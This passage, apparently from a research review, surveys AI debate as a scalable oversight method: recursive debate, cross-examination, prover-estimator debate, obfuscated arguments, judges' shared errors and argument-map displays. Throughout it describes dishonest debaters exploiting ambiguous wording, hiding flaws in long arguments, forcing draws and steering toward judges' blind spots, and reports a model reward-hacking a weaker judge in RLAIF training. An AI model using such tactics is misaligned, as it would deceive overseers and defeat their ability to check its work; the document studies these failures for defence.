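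The rules didn't specify who should choose the branch, so to be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which of the challenged objections to pursue. Barnes later described a different rule to Filan, under which either debater could choose by giving up a few points. An honest debater would win the points back by exposing a mistake, while a dishonest one attacking a sound argument would keep losing points without finding one.

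#### Cross-examination

Narrowing the debate to one claim created a new problem, because the judge no longer saw how a debater had used the same words elsewhere. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside it, one side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The ice alone does displace more water, but the water spills over only if the ice and air together displace more, and they don't. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the part the opponent challenged.

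Cross-examination addresses this by letting a debater question a copy of its opponent, saved when the opponent wrote the ambiguous words. The copy has no record of which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't tailor its answer. If it answers "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the conclusion that water spills over. If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

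In the drug debate, the opponent could ask a copy of the defender, saved just after it stated the root claim, whether "hospital admissions" includes admissions after a patient stops treatment. If the copy answers yes, subclaim C is false. If it answers no, the official learns that the root claim covers less than she thought.

Developers can save copies of an AI system and question them, but the OpenAI team was working with human debaters and had to approximate this. When a debater seemed to have changed an answer to suit later events, the players went back to the earlier round, settled the answer and replayed the debate from there. The researchers also designed a version for teams of two but hadn't tested it.

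#### How much the team measured

Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate, but they don't report how close any version came. They say that cross-examination "also seems to help in practice", but they report no accuracy figures for debates with and without it, or with and without recursion. Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for the work, and in one debate she played both sides herself.

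The team also told the judges that exactly one debater was honest, so the judges could accept anything both sides agreed on. A real overseer would lack that guarantee, and two AI systems could agree on something false.

The trials are therefore useful mainly as a record of how debates between people go wrong. The fixes are plausible, and each responds to a failure the team saw, but the trials don't show that recursion makes judges more accurate. The team also didn't solve the problem of arguments that are too long or confusing for the honest debater to find the flaw.

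### Limiting the work of an honest debater

The 2018 theorem allows debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited power. The debates are called "doubly efficient" because the work is manageable for both the honest debater and the judge.

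In the simplest version, the defender writes out every step of its work. The opponent either accepts all the steps or points to one it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Cross-examination keeps the defender's account consistent and spares the judge from reading all of it. If the task has T steps, an honest debater's effort grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than the task itself. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is.

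The opponent can find the flaw because it can check all the work. In the tree with 81 claims at the bottom, it would examine all 81 and direct the judge to one.

People often disagree about a step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version in which the defender predicts how people would judge it. In their example, the defender is an AI system reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study because of a clear flaw in the methods, and predicts that three quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If the opponent objects, human raters judge the question, and the defender wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

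The number of ratings doesn't depend on the length of the review, but it can still be enormous. It depends on how strongly the final result reacts to small changes in people's answers. If a change in the answers never causes a larger change in the result, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A practical version might need far fewer, since proofs like this rarely aim for the smallest possible number.

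The method also requires that the AI systems predict human judgements very accurately, and that people could check the whole argument step by step if they had the time. The second requirement makes the method better suited to a review of published studies than to a conclusion an AI system reached in a way nobody can follow.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to look at grows only with the logarithm of the input's size, to around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. The judge reads the opponent's claim about where the mistake is, then looks up a few values there. This result again assumes debaters with unlimited power, and it counts bits rather than minutes. A person judging whether a trial should count a certain admission needs to read far more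 than 20 bits. The paper doesn't test the result with people, and it lists testing with AI debaters as future work.

### Choosing a branch without knowing where the flaw is

In doubly-efficient debate, the judge doesn't have to work through the entire tree, but the AI systems do, and it may be far too large for them. Li and colleagues propose a protocol meant to avoid visiting most of the tree. The opponent only has to understand how the root claim depends on its subclaims and then pick one at random with suitable probabilities, which it can do without knowing which subclaims are false.

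Their example is a claim that is true only if most papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the defender says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the defender is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of picking a false subclaim.

If the defender had said that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake could overturn it, and a random pick might find that mistake only 1 time in 50. The opponent can then object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the defender loses. Li and colleagues think this is fair, because people should distrust an argument that depends on many uncertain judgements and fails if one of them is wrong.

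A number called fractional block sensitivity, or ρ, measures this sensitivity. The opponent gives every subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. In the example with 66 supporting papers, each paper gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. The opponent then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If errors have overturned the conclusion, the opponent has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false subclaim.

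The debate then repeats this with the chosen subclaim. If the root claim is false, the chance that every subclaim chosen over d levels is also false is at least 1 in ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are four levels, one debate exposes a false root claim at least 1 time in 256. About 770 debates, each ending in one human check, would expose it with 95% probability. If every claim had 99 subclaims, the full tree would have about 96 million claims at the bottom.

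The saving is very large, but 770 checks are still far more than the one check needed when an opponent knows where the flaw is. The checks also have to be almost perfect, because Li and colleagues' proof treats the human judge as always right. If people wrongly rejected 1% of sound claims, they would make about eight false objections in 770 checks, so nearly every true root claim would fail. Having several people repeat each check would help, but it would take more time.

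The protocol doesn't help with an argument like the one for the drug, which needs every subclaim to hold, because ρ then equals the number of subclaims. With three subclaims under each claim and four levels, the guaranteed chance of finding the flaw is 1 in 81, the same as for a random pick from the bottom of the tree. If the rules capped sensitivity below the number of subclaims, the defender would lose even with a sound argument.

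Li and colleagues prove that if the only way to learn how people would judge a claim is to ask them, no other protocol can do substantially better on the same tree. To get a substantially better protocol, researchers would have to assume more about human judgement or about what the opponent knows. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that an AI system with no opponent can be enough for some problems, including those where errors in a small share of the judgements wouldn't change the result.

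A claim tree should include independent lines of support where the subject allows it. The official could then accept the conclusion even if one line were wrong, and an opponent with limited knowledge would have a fair chance of exposing a false claim. But some claims depend on a single fact, such as which admissions a trial counted, and for those the opponent has to know which branch to pick.

### Narrowing a dispute through cooperation

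Two AI systems can also look for where they disagree without trying to beat each other. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) start with two advisers that have given different answers to the same question. In each round, both identify the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree, and then keep their own answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, then a judge reads the exchange and answers the question.

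The judges were two weaker language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, so the results are not direct evidence about people. Jiang and colleagues selected 620 cases from three sets of very difficult questions. In each case, exactly one of the two advisers was right at the start.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking as advisers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
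| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two advisers writing independently | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always taking the better adviser's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 13 points on average, but debate was a weak baseline. On each question, one of the two advisers was right, so picking an answer at random would have scored 50%. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, reading two independent arguments worked better than disagreement resolution. Always taking the initial answer of the adviser with the better record would have scored slightly higher on average than disagreement resolution.

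The method also gave the judge, GPT-4o-mini, almost no cruxes to settle, so the experiment can't show whether a weak judge settles them well. The two advisers ended in agreement in 607 cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer in all but two. In a separate comparison of judges, the weakest did better with disagreement resolution and the stronger ones did slightly better with debate.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, and they warn of "agreement traps", where both advisers settle on a wrong answer. In the drug example, two cooperative advisers that both missed the footnote would agree that the drug reduced admissions, and a judge like GPT-4o-mini would almost certainly accept that claim.

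## When the flaw cannot be found or the judge errs predictably

Recursive debate catches a false claim only if the opponent leads the judge to the faulty step and the judge recognises the fault. But the opponent may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where, and every judge on a panel may make the same mistake about the step.

### Obfuscated arguments

The OpenAI team fixed several problems in its physics debates by changing the rules, but one remained. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often defend a wrong answer with a long argument in which nearly every step was right. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was wrong. A false argument like this, with many plausible steps and a flaw that neither the judge nor the opposing debater can find, is called an obfuscated argument.

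As far as the team could tell, such an argument was possible for every physics question it studied, including the iceberg puzzle. In the examples it published, the only obvious way to find the flaw was to look at every claim in the tree.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is a product of smaller numbers without revealing which ones. The honest debater cites this test and a proof that it is reliable. The dishonest debater says the number has no prime factors, because there are none below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which without finding the factors, and no known method does that in a reasonable time. If the debate moves to one of the claims, the dishonest debater can split it again.

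The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then hears two long arguments and a vague objection to each.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof, so failing to find them means little. The physics arguments offered no such clue, because honest arguments about physics can also be long and one error can ruin them. The team published two honest trees, each with about 30 claims even though less than half of it was written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about a claim at the bottom was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

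If 30 independent claims each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 29%. Yet few people could tell a claim with a 96% chance of being true from one that is certain by looking at it.

This evidence comes from a small group of skilled debaters, and the team gives no figures for how often judges went wrong. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the team replied that it hadn't tested this systematically.

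### One flaw among 1,000 steps

Suppose the AI in the drug example re-analyses the trial in a calculation of 1,000 steps, and one wrong step changes the result. It presents the calculation as a tree, splitting the result into ten subclaims, each of those into ten more, and each of those into ten steps. The opponent has good reason to doubt the result, because several other trials found no benefit, but it doesn't know which step is wrong. If it guesses at each level, it reaches the faulty step on average once in 1,000 debates, as often as the official would by picking a step at random. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, she would have to check 950 different steps.

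The judge's own mistakes would affect her verdict more than the flaw would. If she wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps and always recognises the faulty one, checking one random step leads her to reject 1.0% of true arguments and 1.1% of false ones.

Her chances are much better if the conclusion still holds when a few steps are wrong. If it fails only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, a random check finds a wrong step at least one time in ten, and 29 checks find one with 95% probability. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only when a random search would probably find its flaws, either because the argument is small or because its conclusion holds despite a few errors. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments like that.

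### What the obvious remedies cost

An official could refuse to consider long arguments, insist on shorter ones, or decline to give a verdict. In an invented set of 100 claims, 30 true claims and 30 false ones come with short arguments, which the official always judges correctly. The other 40 claims, half of them true, come with long arguments, and neither she nor the opponent can tell the good arguments from the bad.

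| Rule for long arguments | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unless the opponent finds a flaw | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0 |
| Reject | 30 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 |
| Demand a short argument, which exists for half of the 20 true claims | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 |
| Leave undecided | 30 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 40 |

Rejecting every large tree replaces 20 wrong acceptances with 20 wrong rejections, so accuracy stays at 80%. This is an improvement only if accepting a false claim does more harm than rejecting a true one.

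Requiring a short argument seems to be the best option, but its value depends on how many true claims have one. A reader of *Debate update* suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments first and then quote from each other's. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out in full, though it is probably close to how debates would run in practice. Experts often know things that they can't justify briefly to a layperson. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that a certain approach will get messy, but turning that experience into steps anyone can check could take an enormous tree. An opponent who tries to convince the judge that an argument is suspiciously complicated faces the same difficulty.

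Leaving debates undecided avoids wrong verdicts, but 20 true claims then get no verdict. If the official has to act anyway and treats "undecided" as "no", she is again rejecting every long argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) notes that a dishonest debater can force a draw with obfuscated arguments. A debater that would otherwise lose has an incentive to do this if a draw is penalized less than a defeat.

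According to *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a research agenda that Anthropic drew up with New York University lets a debate end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case, partly as a defence against obfuscated arguments. The judge reads one continuous transcript instead of a tree of arguments. The plan allows for some questions needing enormous resources to settle and others becoming impossible to settle.

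The experiments in the update didn't test this option. A language-model judge chose between two answers to a question about a story it couldn't see, after reading one opening statement for each answer. The debaters wrote their statements without seeing each other's. Training raised the judge's accuracy on new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%, while judges that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. A model can therefore learn to judge short statements backed by verified quotations, but this result has little bearing on long arguments with a hidden flaw.

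### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the opponent an easier job. It no longer has to name the faulty step, only to estimate how likely each step is to be true. One debater, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, supplies the probabilities. In the version of July 2026, which corrects an error in the original theorem, a debate runs as follows:

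1. The prover says whether the root claim is true or false. The estimator gives the probability that it is true. The prover earns a small starting reward, which on average is larger the more probability the estimator gave to the prover's answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's figure is too low, too high or about right, then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
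4. A program works out what these probabilities imply for the claim above and compares the result with the estimator's earlier figure. (It does this by random draws, so the rewards are right on average.) If the new figure differs in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains the difference and the estimator loses it. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4 with it. The stakes grow with each level.
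6. At the bottom, a person judges the last claim, and the program compares that verdict with the estimator's figure.

Suppose the estimator gives the drug claim a 20% chance of being true. The prover challenges this as too low and offers subclaims A, B and C. The estimator gives them 95%, 90% and 50% and treats them as independent, which implies 43% for the root claim. This is inconsistent with the original 20%, and the prover gains the difference, 0.23, on average. The prover then picks C and challenges its 50% as too low. If a person now judges C directly, the prover gains 0.5 times that level's higher stakes when the person accepts C and loses the same amount when the person rejects it.

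Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims. One is false, but neither side knows which. In recursive debate, an opponent would have to pick one and be wrong nine times in ten. Here, the estimator can predict that exactly one of the ten is false, which gives each a 90% chance of being true. That is consistent with its prediction that the root claim is false, so the prover has no contradiction to exploit. If the prover picks a subclaim and disputes the 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. The prover also gets no starting reward, because the estimator assigned its answer zero probability of being right.

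#### The stability assumption

A dishonest estimator could say exactly the same about a true claim whose ten subclaims are all true. The prover would then gain only 0.1 for exposing an estimator that was completely wrong about the root claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by assuming that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If the chance of error in each subclaim is at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most

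ρ × ε

ρ is the same measure of sensitivity that Li and colleagues use. It is 4 in the paper's example, where the claim is that most studies find a drug effective and two thirds of them do. It is 10 for an argument that needs all ten of its subclaims.

#### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem shows that a prover can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels, however the estimator plays, provided the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its way of splitting the claim is stable. It also shows that for any prover, some estimator with comparable computing power limits the average reward to roughly 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover trained to maximize its reward should therefore learn to answer correctly.

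Stability matters only for the first part. A dishonest prover gains nothing by making an unstable argument. But if an honest prover can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim because it can't distinguish it from a false one. This problem is likely to affect mathematical proofs most, and the paper suggests using proof-checking software for them.

The guarantee is about average rewards, so the verdict in any single debate can still be wrong. The rewards can also be tiny. With four levels, the honest prover's guaranteed minimum is 1/1,024 when ρ is 4 and 1/100,000 when ρ is 10, so training might need a huge number of debates to detect a difference that small. For the drug tree, with three subclaims and two levels, the minimum is a more manageable 1/27.

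Another obstacle is that the estimator's workload rises steeply with the number of subclaims per split. All else equal, going from three subclaims to ten multiplies the proof's limit on this workload by about seven million. Splitting a claim about published research into 60 studies at once would be hopeless unless a real estimator could do far better than the proof requires.

Buhl and colleagues point out that the protocol also lacks cross-examination. A prover could therefore give a word one meaning in one branch and a different meaning elsewhere, as the dishonest debater did with "the iceberg".

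The paper reports no experiments with people or language models. Like most of the theory, it assumes that the person's verdict at the bottom of the tree is correct.

### Errors that judges share

Buhl and colleagues set out what developers would have to assume about judges before relying on debate. They sketch a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting) for an AI that does research inside an AI company. Developers need evidence that judges rarely make systematic mistakes, such as those caused by a common bias, because these won't even out over many training debates the way random mistakes should.

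Trial debates on questions with known answers could supply some of this evidence. But good judgement in mathematics might not carry over to questions that nobody can check. Nobody knows how low the error rate has to be, either. If a model stands in for the human judges during training, developers also need evidence that it imitates them accurately. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to secure, and they don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind.

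Averaging removes only the errors that differ from judge to judge. Suppose each judge's estimate of a probability is typically off by 20 points in a random direction, and every judge also guesses 15 points too high. If 25 judges give independent estimates, the random error in their average shrinks to about 4 points (20 divided by the square root of 25), but the average is still 15 points too high.

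The same applies to votes. The classic argument for trusting a majority is the Condorcet jury theorem, which assumes that voters are right more often than wrong and make their mistakes independently (*Bridging Dependence*, 2026). Every judge in the table is right 80% of the time overall. But in the "shared mistakes" columns, one claim in five is misleading, and judges are right only 40% of the time on those claims and 90% of the time on the others.

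| Judges voting | Independent mistakes: accuracy | Shared mistakes: accuracy | Shared mistakes: accuracy on misleading claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 85% | 35% |
| 9 | 98% | 85% | 27% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 80% | 2% |

A small jury helps a little in the second case because it corrects occasional mistakes on the ordinary claims. A very large jury does no better overall than a single judge, and it gets nearly all of the misleading claims wrong.

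Some evidence of this comes from language models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) collected several votes from the same model and took the majority. On one test set, a formula that assumed independent mistakes was off from the majority's actual accuracy by about 8 percentage points in a typical case, while one that allowed for shared mistakes was off by less than 1. Copies of one model should resemble each other more than people do, so human juries probably gain more from voting. When Carro and colleagues grouped people in threes, the majority vote was about as accurate as it would be if their mistakes were independent.

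#### Debaters that look for blind spots

Debaters trained to win will vary how often they present misleading claims. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots. If this raised the share of misleading claims in the table from one in five to three in five, a single judge would be right 60% of the time and a jury of nine only 56%.

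Voudouris proposes juries of human judges as a partial remedy. He expects them to help when jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated and to make matters worse when jurors share a bias. The proposal is an analysis and has not been tested, so it remains unclear which mistakes people share when they judge arguments.

In Rahman and colleagues' Covid-19 study, one-sided advice made people with mainstream views less accurate and sceptics more accurate, so a mixed jury might avoid some shared errors on such topics. Missing evidence looks like a harder problem for a mixed jury. Ought's judges often failed to notice it, and people of any background can overlook it. One person who asks which admissions the trial counted would probably help the official more than a more varied jury would.

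In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that researchers have paid strikingly little attention to the human judgements on which AI training depends. They list five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased judgement and the difficulty of checking work that requires expertise the supervisor lacks.

### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to make debate safe even when nobody knows which questions judges get wrong. He assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrong, and lets the opponent replace the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a claim wins only if some argument for it holds up no matter which answers the opponent replaces.

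Irving suggests saving a copy of the opponent at the start, so that the opponent can't change its choices partway through. The copy decides which answers to overrule, and sampled questions show whether it does so too often. But the copy would have to think through much of the debate in advance, which could be very hard.

He also identifies a gap in the assumption. Judges might be wrong on only 1 in 1,000 of the questions people normally face, but debaters could learn to raise mostly the questions that judges get wrong. The error rate on the questions that trained debaters raise would be more relevant, but nobody can assume in advance that it is low.

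In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε without known right answers to compare with. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. That would find roughly the most protection that still allows useful progress, but it would not show that this much protection is enough.

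Wei Dai also worried that an opponent could use its whole allowance on the few questions that matter. If there were a million possible questions and ε were 1 in 1,000, the opponent could overrule 1,000 answers. A sound version of the drug argument rests on a handful of facts, and the opponent could overrule the answer about every one. As with the stability assumption, the protection means giving up true claims that depend on a few pieces of evidence.

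### Training debaters against a fixed judge

Researchers can watch a language model learn a judge's weaknesses during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it according to a weaker model's verdicts, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Reward hacking occurs when the trained model earns more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of improving its answers. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

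In the basic version, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, it also read a critique. The same model learned to be both solver and critic, and the two roles split a fixed reward according to the judge's votes.

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell while its rewards kept rising, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the right answers. Avoiding the later decline matters more in practice than the modest two-point gain, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

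The judge in debate also favoured long critiques, so when critiques could be any length, the critic soon won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Late in training, the critic rarely conceded that a solution was correct, even when the researchers had told it to confirm correct ones. A critic rewarded for winning has a reason to attack sound arguments too, so the judge still has to recognise bad objections.

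A rebuttal by the solver made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped when the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Extra rounds may therefore be more useful to judges who can't work out the answer themselves, although people differ from a weakened language model in many other ways.

Kenton and colleagues also tested two changes similar to proposed remedies for long arguments. In preliminary tests, allowing debates to end in a draw worked no better than training without a critic, and sometimes worse. When there was no critic, asking the solver to show its work in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and led to a rapid decline. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. A numbered list is much simpler than a claim tree, but in this test, showing the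 steps wasn't enough to protect the judge.

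## Showing the tree as a diagram or as text

Numbered steps did not protect the language-model judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, but people may gain more from layout because they can keep only a few things in mind at once. Two recent experiments compared showing language models' reasoning as graphs and as text, one with logic and picture puzzles and the other with school mathematics. Older research on teaching and safety engineering adds some evidence, but mostly about memory and comprehension.

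### Why layout can matter

Related statements in a written argument are often far apart. Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013), in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory*, point out that readers have to link claims and objections across paragraphs or pages, which takes attention away from the content. An argument map is a diagram with each statement in a box and lines showing which statements support or oppose which. Because readers can see these connections without searching for them, they should have more working memory left to check them.

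In the drug example, a written version might have the hospital records in its second paragraph, the doctors' review in its sixth, and the conclusion that the count left no admissions out in its ninth. A map puts C1 and C2 directly under C, so the official can see that C rests on just these two facts and ask whether they are enough, though page 163 would still be missing from the map.

Readers of a diagram also have to learn what the colours and lines mean and where to start, and a large diagram won't fit on a screen. Wang and colleagues showed an early version of their graphs to ten people who used language models every day. One complained, "I still had to read a lot of text." Another found it exhausting to keep dragging the map around. A third suggested a limit of three or four layers with three to five boxes in each, or about 20 boxes at most. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and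 Christiano published have about 30 claims each, which would exceed that limit.

### An argument map against organised text

In the finished version of Graphionale, Wang and colleagues shortened the statement in each box to a few words. Readers could open or close branches and hover over a box to see its full statement. Colours and line styles distinguished support from objections. The text version presented the same full statements under headings and bullet points, much like an ordinary chatbot answer. This formatting makes it a stronger baseline than a solid block of prose.

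The 204 participants, recruited online in the United States, each saw one format and one kind of puzzle. In the verbal puzzles, they had to work out, for example, when someone could have gone to the park given the rest of their day, or the order of seven objects. In the visual puzzles, they had to choose the shape that completed a grid with a hidden pattern. On each of the 15 questions, participants gave an answer, read the AI's rationale and answered again. Four of the five incorrect rationales were on hard questions.

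The table shows the score with the map minus the score with text, in percentage points. Under-trust is the share of correct rationales that people rejected. Error correction is the share of incorrect rationales that people rejected while also giving the right answer. Appropriate trust is the share of all cases in which people accepted a correct rationale or rejected an incorrect one. The figures marked "about" are not in the paper but follow from its other results.

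| Measure | Verbal, all questions | Verbal, hard questions | Visual, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | −14 (p = 0.033) | −20 (p = 0.002) | about +11 |
| Error correction | +13 (p = 0.040) | +18 (p = 0.002) | −23 (p < 0.001) |
| Under-trust | about +3 | about +4 | +19 (p < 0.001) |
| Appropriate trust | about +3 | +6 (p = 0.064) | −17 (p < 0.001) |

#### Verbal puzzles

The 20-point drop in over-trust on hard verbal questions is the best evidence so far that drawing an argument as a map helps people reject wrong AI reasoning. The results for hard questions remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, but those for all verbal questions do not. Over-trust is also the mistake that most needs fixing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the most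 frequent error in experiments on AI-assisted decisions.

The map made no clear difference on easy verbal questions. Wang and colleagues see this as part of a wider pattern in which explanations help most on difficult tasks. Splitting also helped Hu and colleagues' automated checkers and Wen and colleagues' programmers most when the material was hard.

Appropriate trust on hard questions rose by only 6 points, which could be due to chance. The gain was small partly because only four in ten of the hard rationales were wrong, so a 20-point drop in over-trust could add at most 8 points. The other 2 points were lost because people with the map also rejected slightly more of the correct rationales, about 4 more in every 100.

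That small increase may be due to chance, but it would matter for an AI system that is usually right. If the effects stayed the same and only 10 of 100 hard rationales were wrong, readers of the map would accept two fewer wrong rationales but reject three or four more correct ones. The map would raise appropriate trust only if the AI were wrong more than about 16% of the time. Someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting false claims might still prefer the map even if the AI were wrong less often than that.

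#### Visual puzzles

On the visual puzzles, the map made people's judgments worse on both easy and hard questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the map didn't suit the task because it turned patterns in a picture into statements in boxes, so readers had to keep the picture in mind while working through a separate diagram. Participants asked for colours and highlighting on the picture itself, including more than a quarter of those who had the text version. Wang and colleagues stress that this result applies to abstract argument maps and doesn't show that diagrams in general are bad for visual tasks.

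They also argue that the map made flawed reasoning look more credible. People spent less time on visual puzzles with the map (28 seconds) than with text (37 seconds), which could mean they felt they understood the reasoning without checking it. But greater credibility can't be the whole explanation, because the clearest change was that people rejected more correct rationales, and the increase in over-trust is not among the paper's statistically significant results.

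The verbal result is more relevant to most AI claims, but the verbal puzzles were unusually clear-cut. Each had one right answer, and the question contained everything needed to find it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions often involve ambiguity and conflicting values, which don't break down neatly into steps. The official who is reading about the drug trial also lacks most of the relevant information.

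### The errors in the maps

Before the experiment, two people checked 180 maps that GPT-5.4 had written, 120 arguing for right answers and 60 for wrong ones. Only five had a structural fault, which in each case was too many connecting lines. Among the maps for right answers, 13% contained unnecessary steps and 8% relied on fine visual details that nobody could reliably confirm in the picture.

The maps for wrong answers contained the three kinds of error described earlier. Half contained a wrong conclusion drawn from valid evidence, 43% contained false or invented evidence, and 17% left out something essential. Some had more than one error. The maps for right answers almost never contained any of the three, so a reader who spots one has good reason to reject the answer.

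Wang and colleagues chose the five incorrect rationales in the experiment to reflect this mix. A typical participant would therefore have seen only about one with missing evidence, and the paper doesn't give separate results for each kind of error. The drop in over-trust probably came mainly from rationales with false evidence or bad inferences, which a reader can find by looking at what the map contains. The drop is weak evidence on whether a map helps people notice a missing premise, the error that misled most of Ought's judges.

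The wrong rationales were also artificial, because the researchers picked a wrong answer at random and had the model argue for it. When a model reaches a wrong answer on its own, its argument may be subtler, because something made that answer seem plausible.

### The format that people prefer

In both kinds of puzzle, people preferred the format that led to worse judgments. On the verbal puzzles, people with the map rated their satisfaction 0.76 points lower on a seven-point scale than people with text. They also found the map less usable and more demanding, although they spent no more time on it. On the visual puzzles, people with the map rated satisfaction (by 0.74 points), engagement and helpfulness higher, even though they too found it more demanding.

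One reason may be that the map made mistakes easy to see. About 23% of people who used it on verbal puzzles linked their confidence in the design to whether the AI's reasoning was right, compared with 6% on visual puzzles. "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic," one wrote. This is a success for a tool meant to expose errors, but a company that chose its display by customer ratings would probably drop the map. Wen and colleagues similarly found that people were no better than chance at predicting which split of a program would help them, so designers need to measure how accurate people's verdicts are rather than rely on ratings.

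#### People who enjoy hard thinking

The map's benefit also depended on how much readers enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Participants answered four questions about this trait before the puzzles, and Wang and colleagues divided each puzzle group at the middle score. On the verbal puzzles, over-trust among people with a higher need for cognition was about 20 points lower with the map than with text (p = 0.024). The format made no reliable difference for people with a lower need for cognition.

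A plausible explanation is that a map shows people where to check but doesn't make them check. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the map may instead have made people who enjoy hard thinking stricter without making them better at telling correct claims from incorrect ones. Across the whole sample, as need for cognition rose, the map reduced over-trust more but also increased under-trust more, and its effect on appropriate trust didn't reliably change.

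Either way, an organisation can't assume that a map will help everyone. Professional reviewers may well score higher on this trait than the general public, but nobody has tested the maps on them.

### Interactive explanations of school mathematics

The other experiment found a larger benefit, and its participants liked the graph. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 125 university students ten explanations of school mathematics problems, with each student seeing one of four formats. The students judged whether each explanation was correct and named the faulty step if they thought it was wrong.

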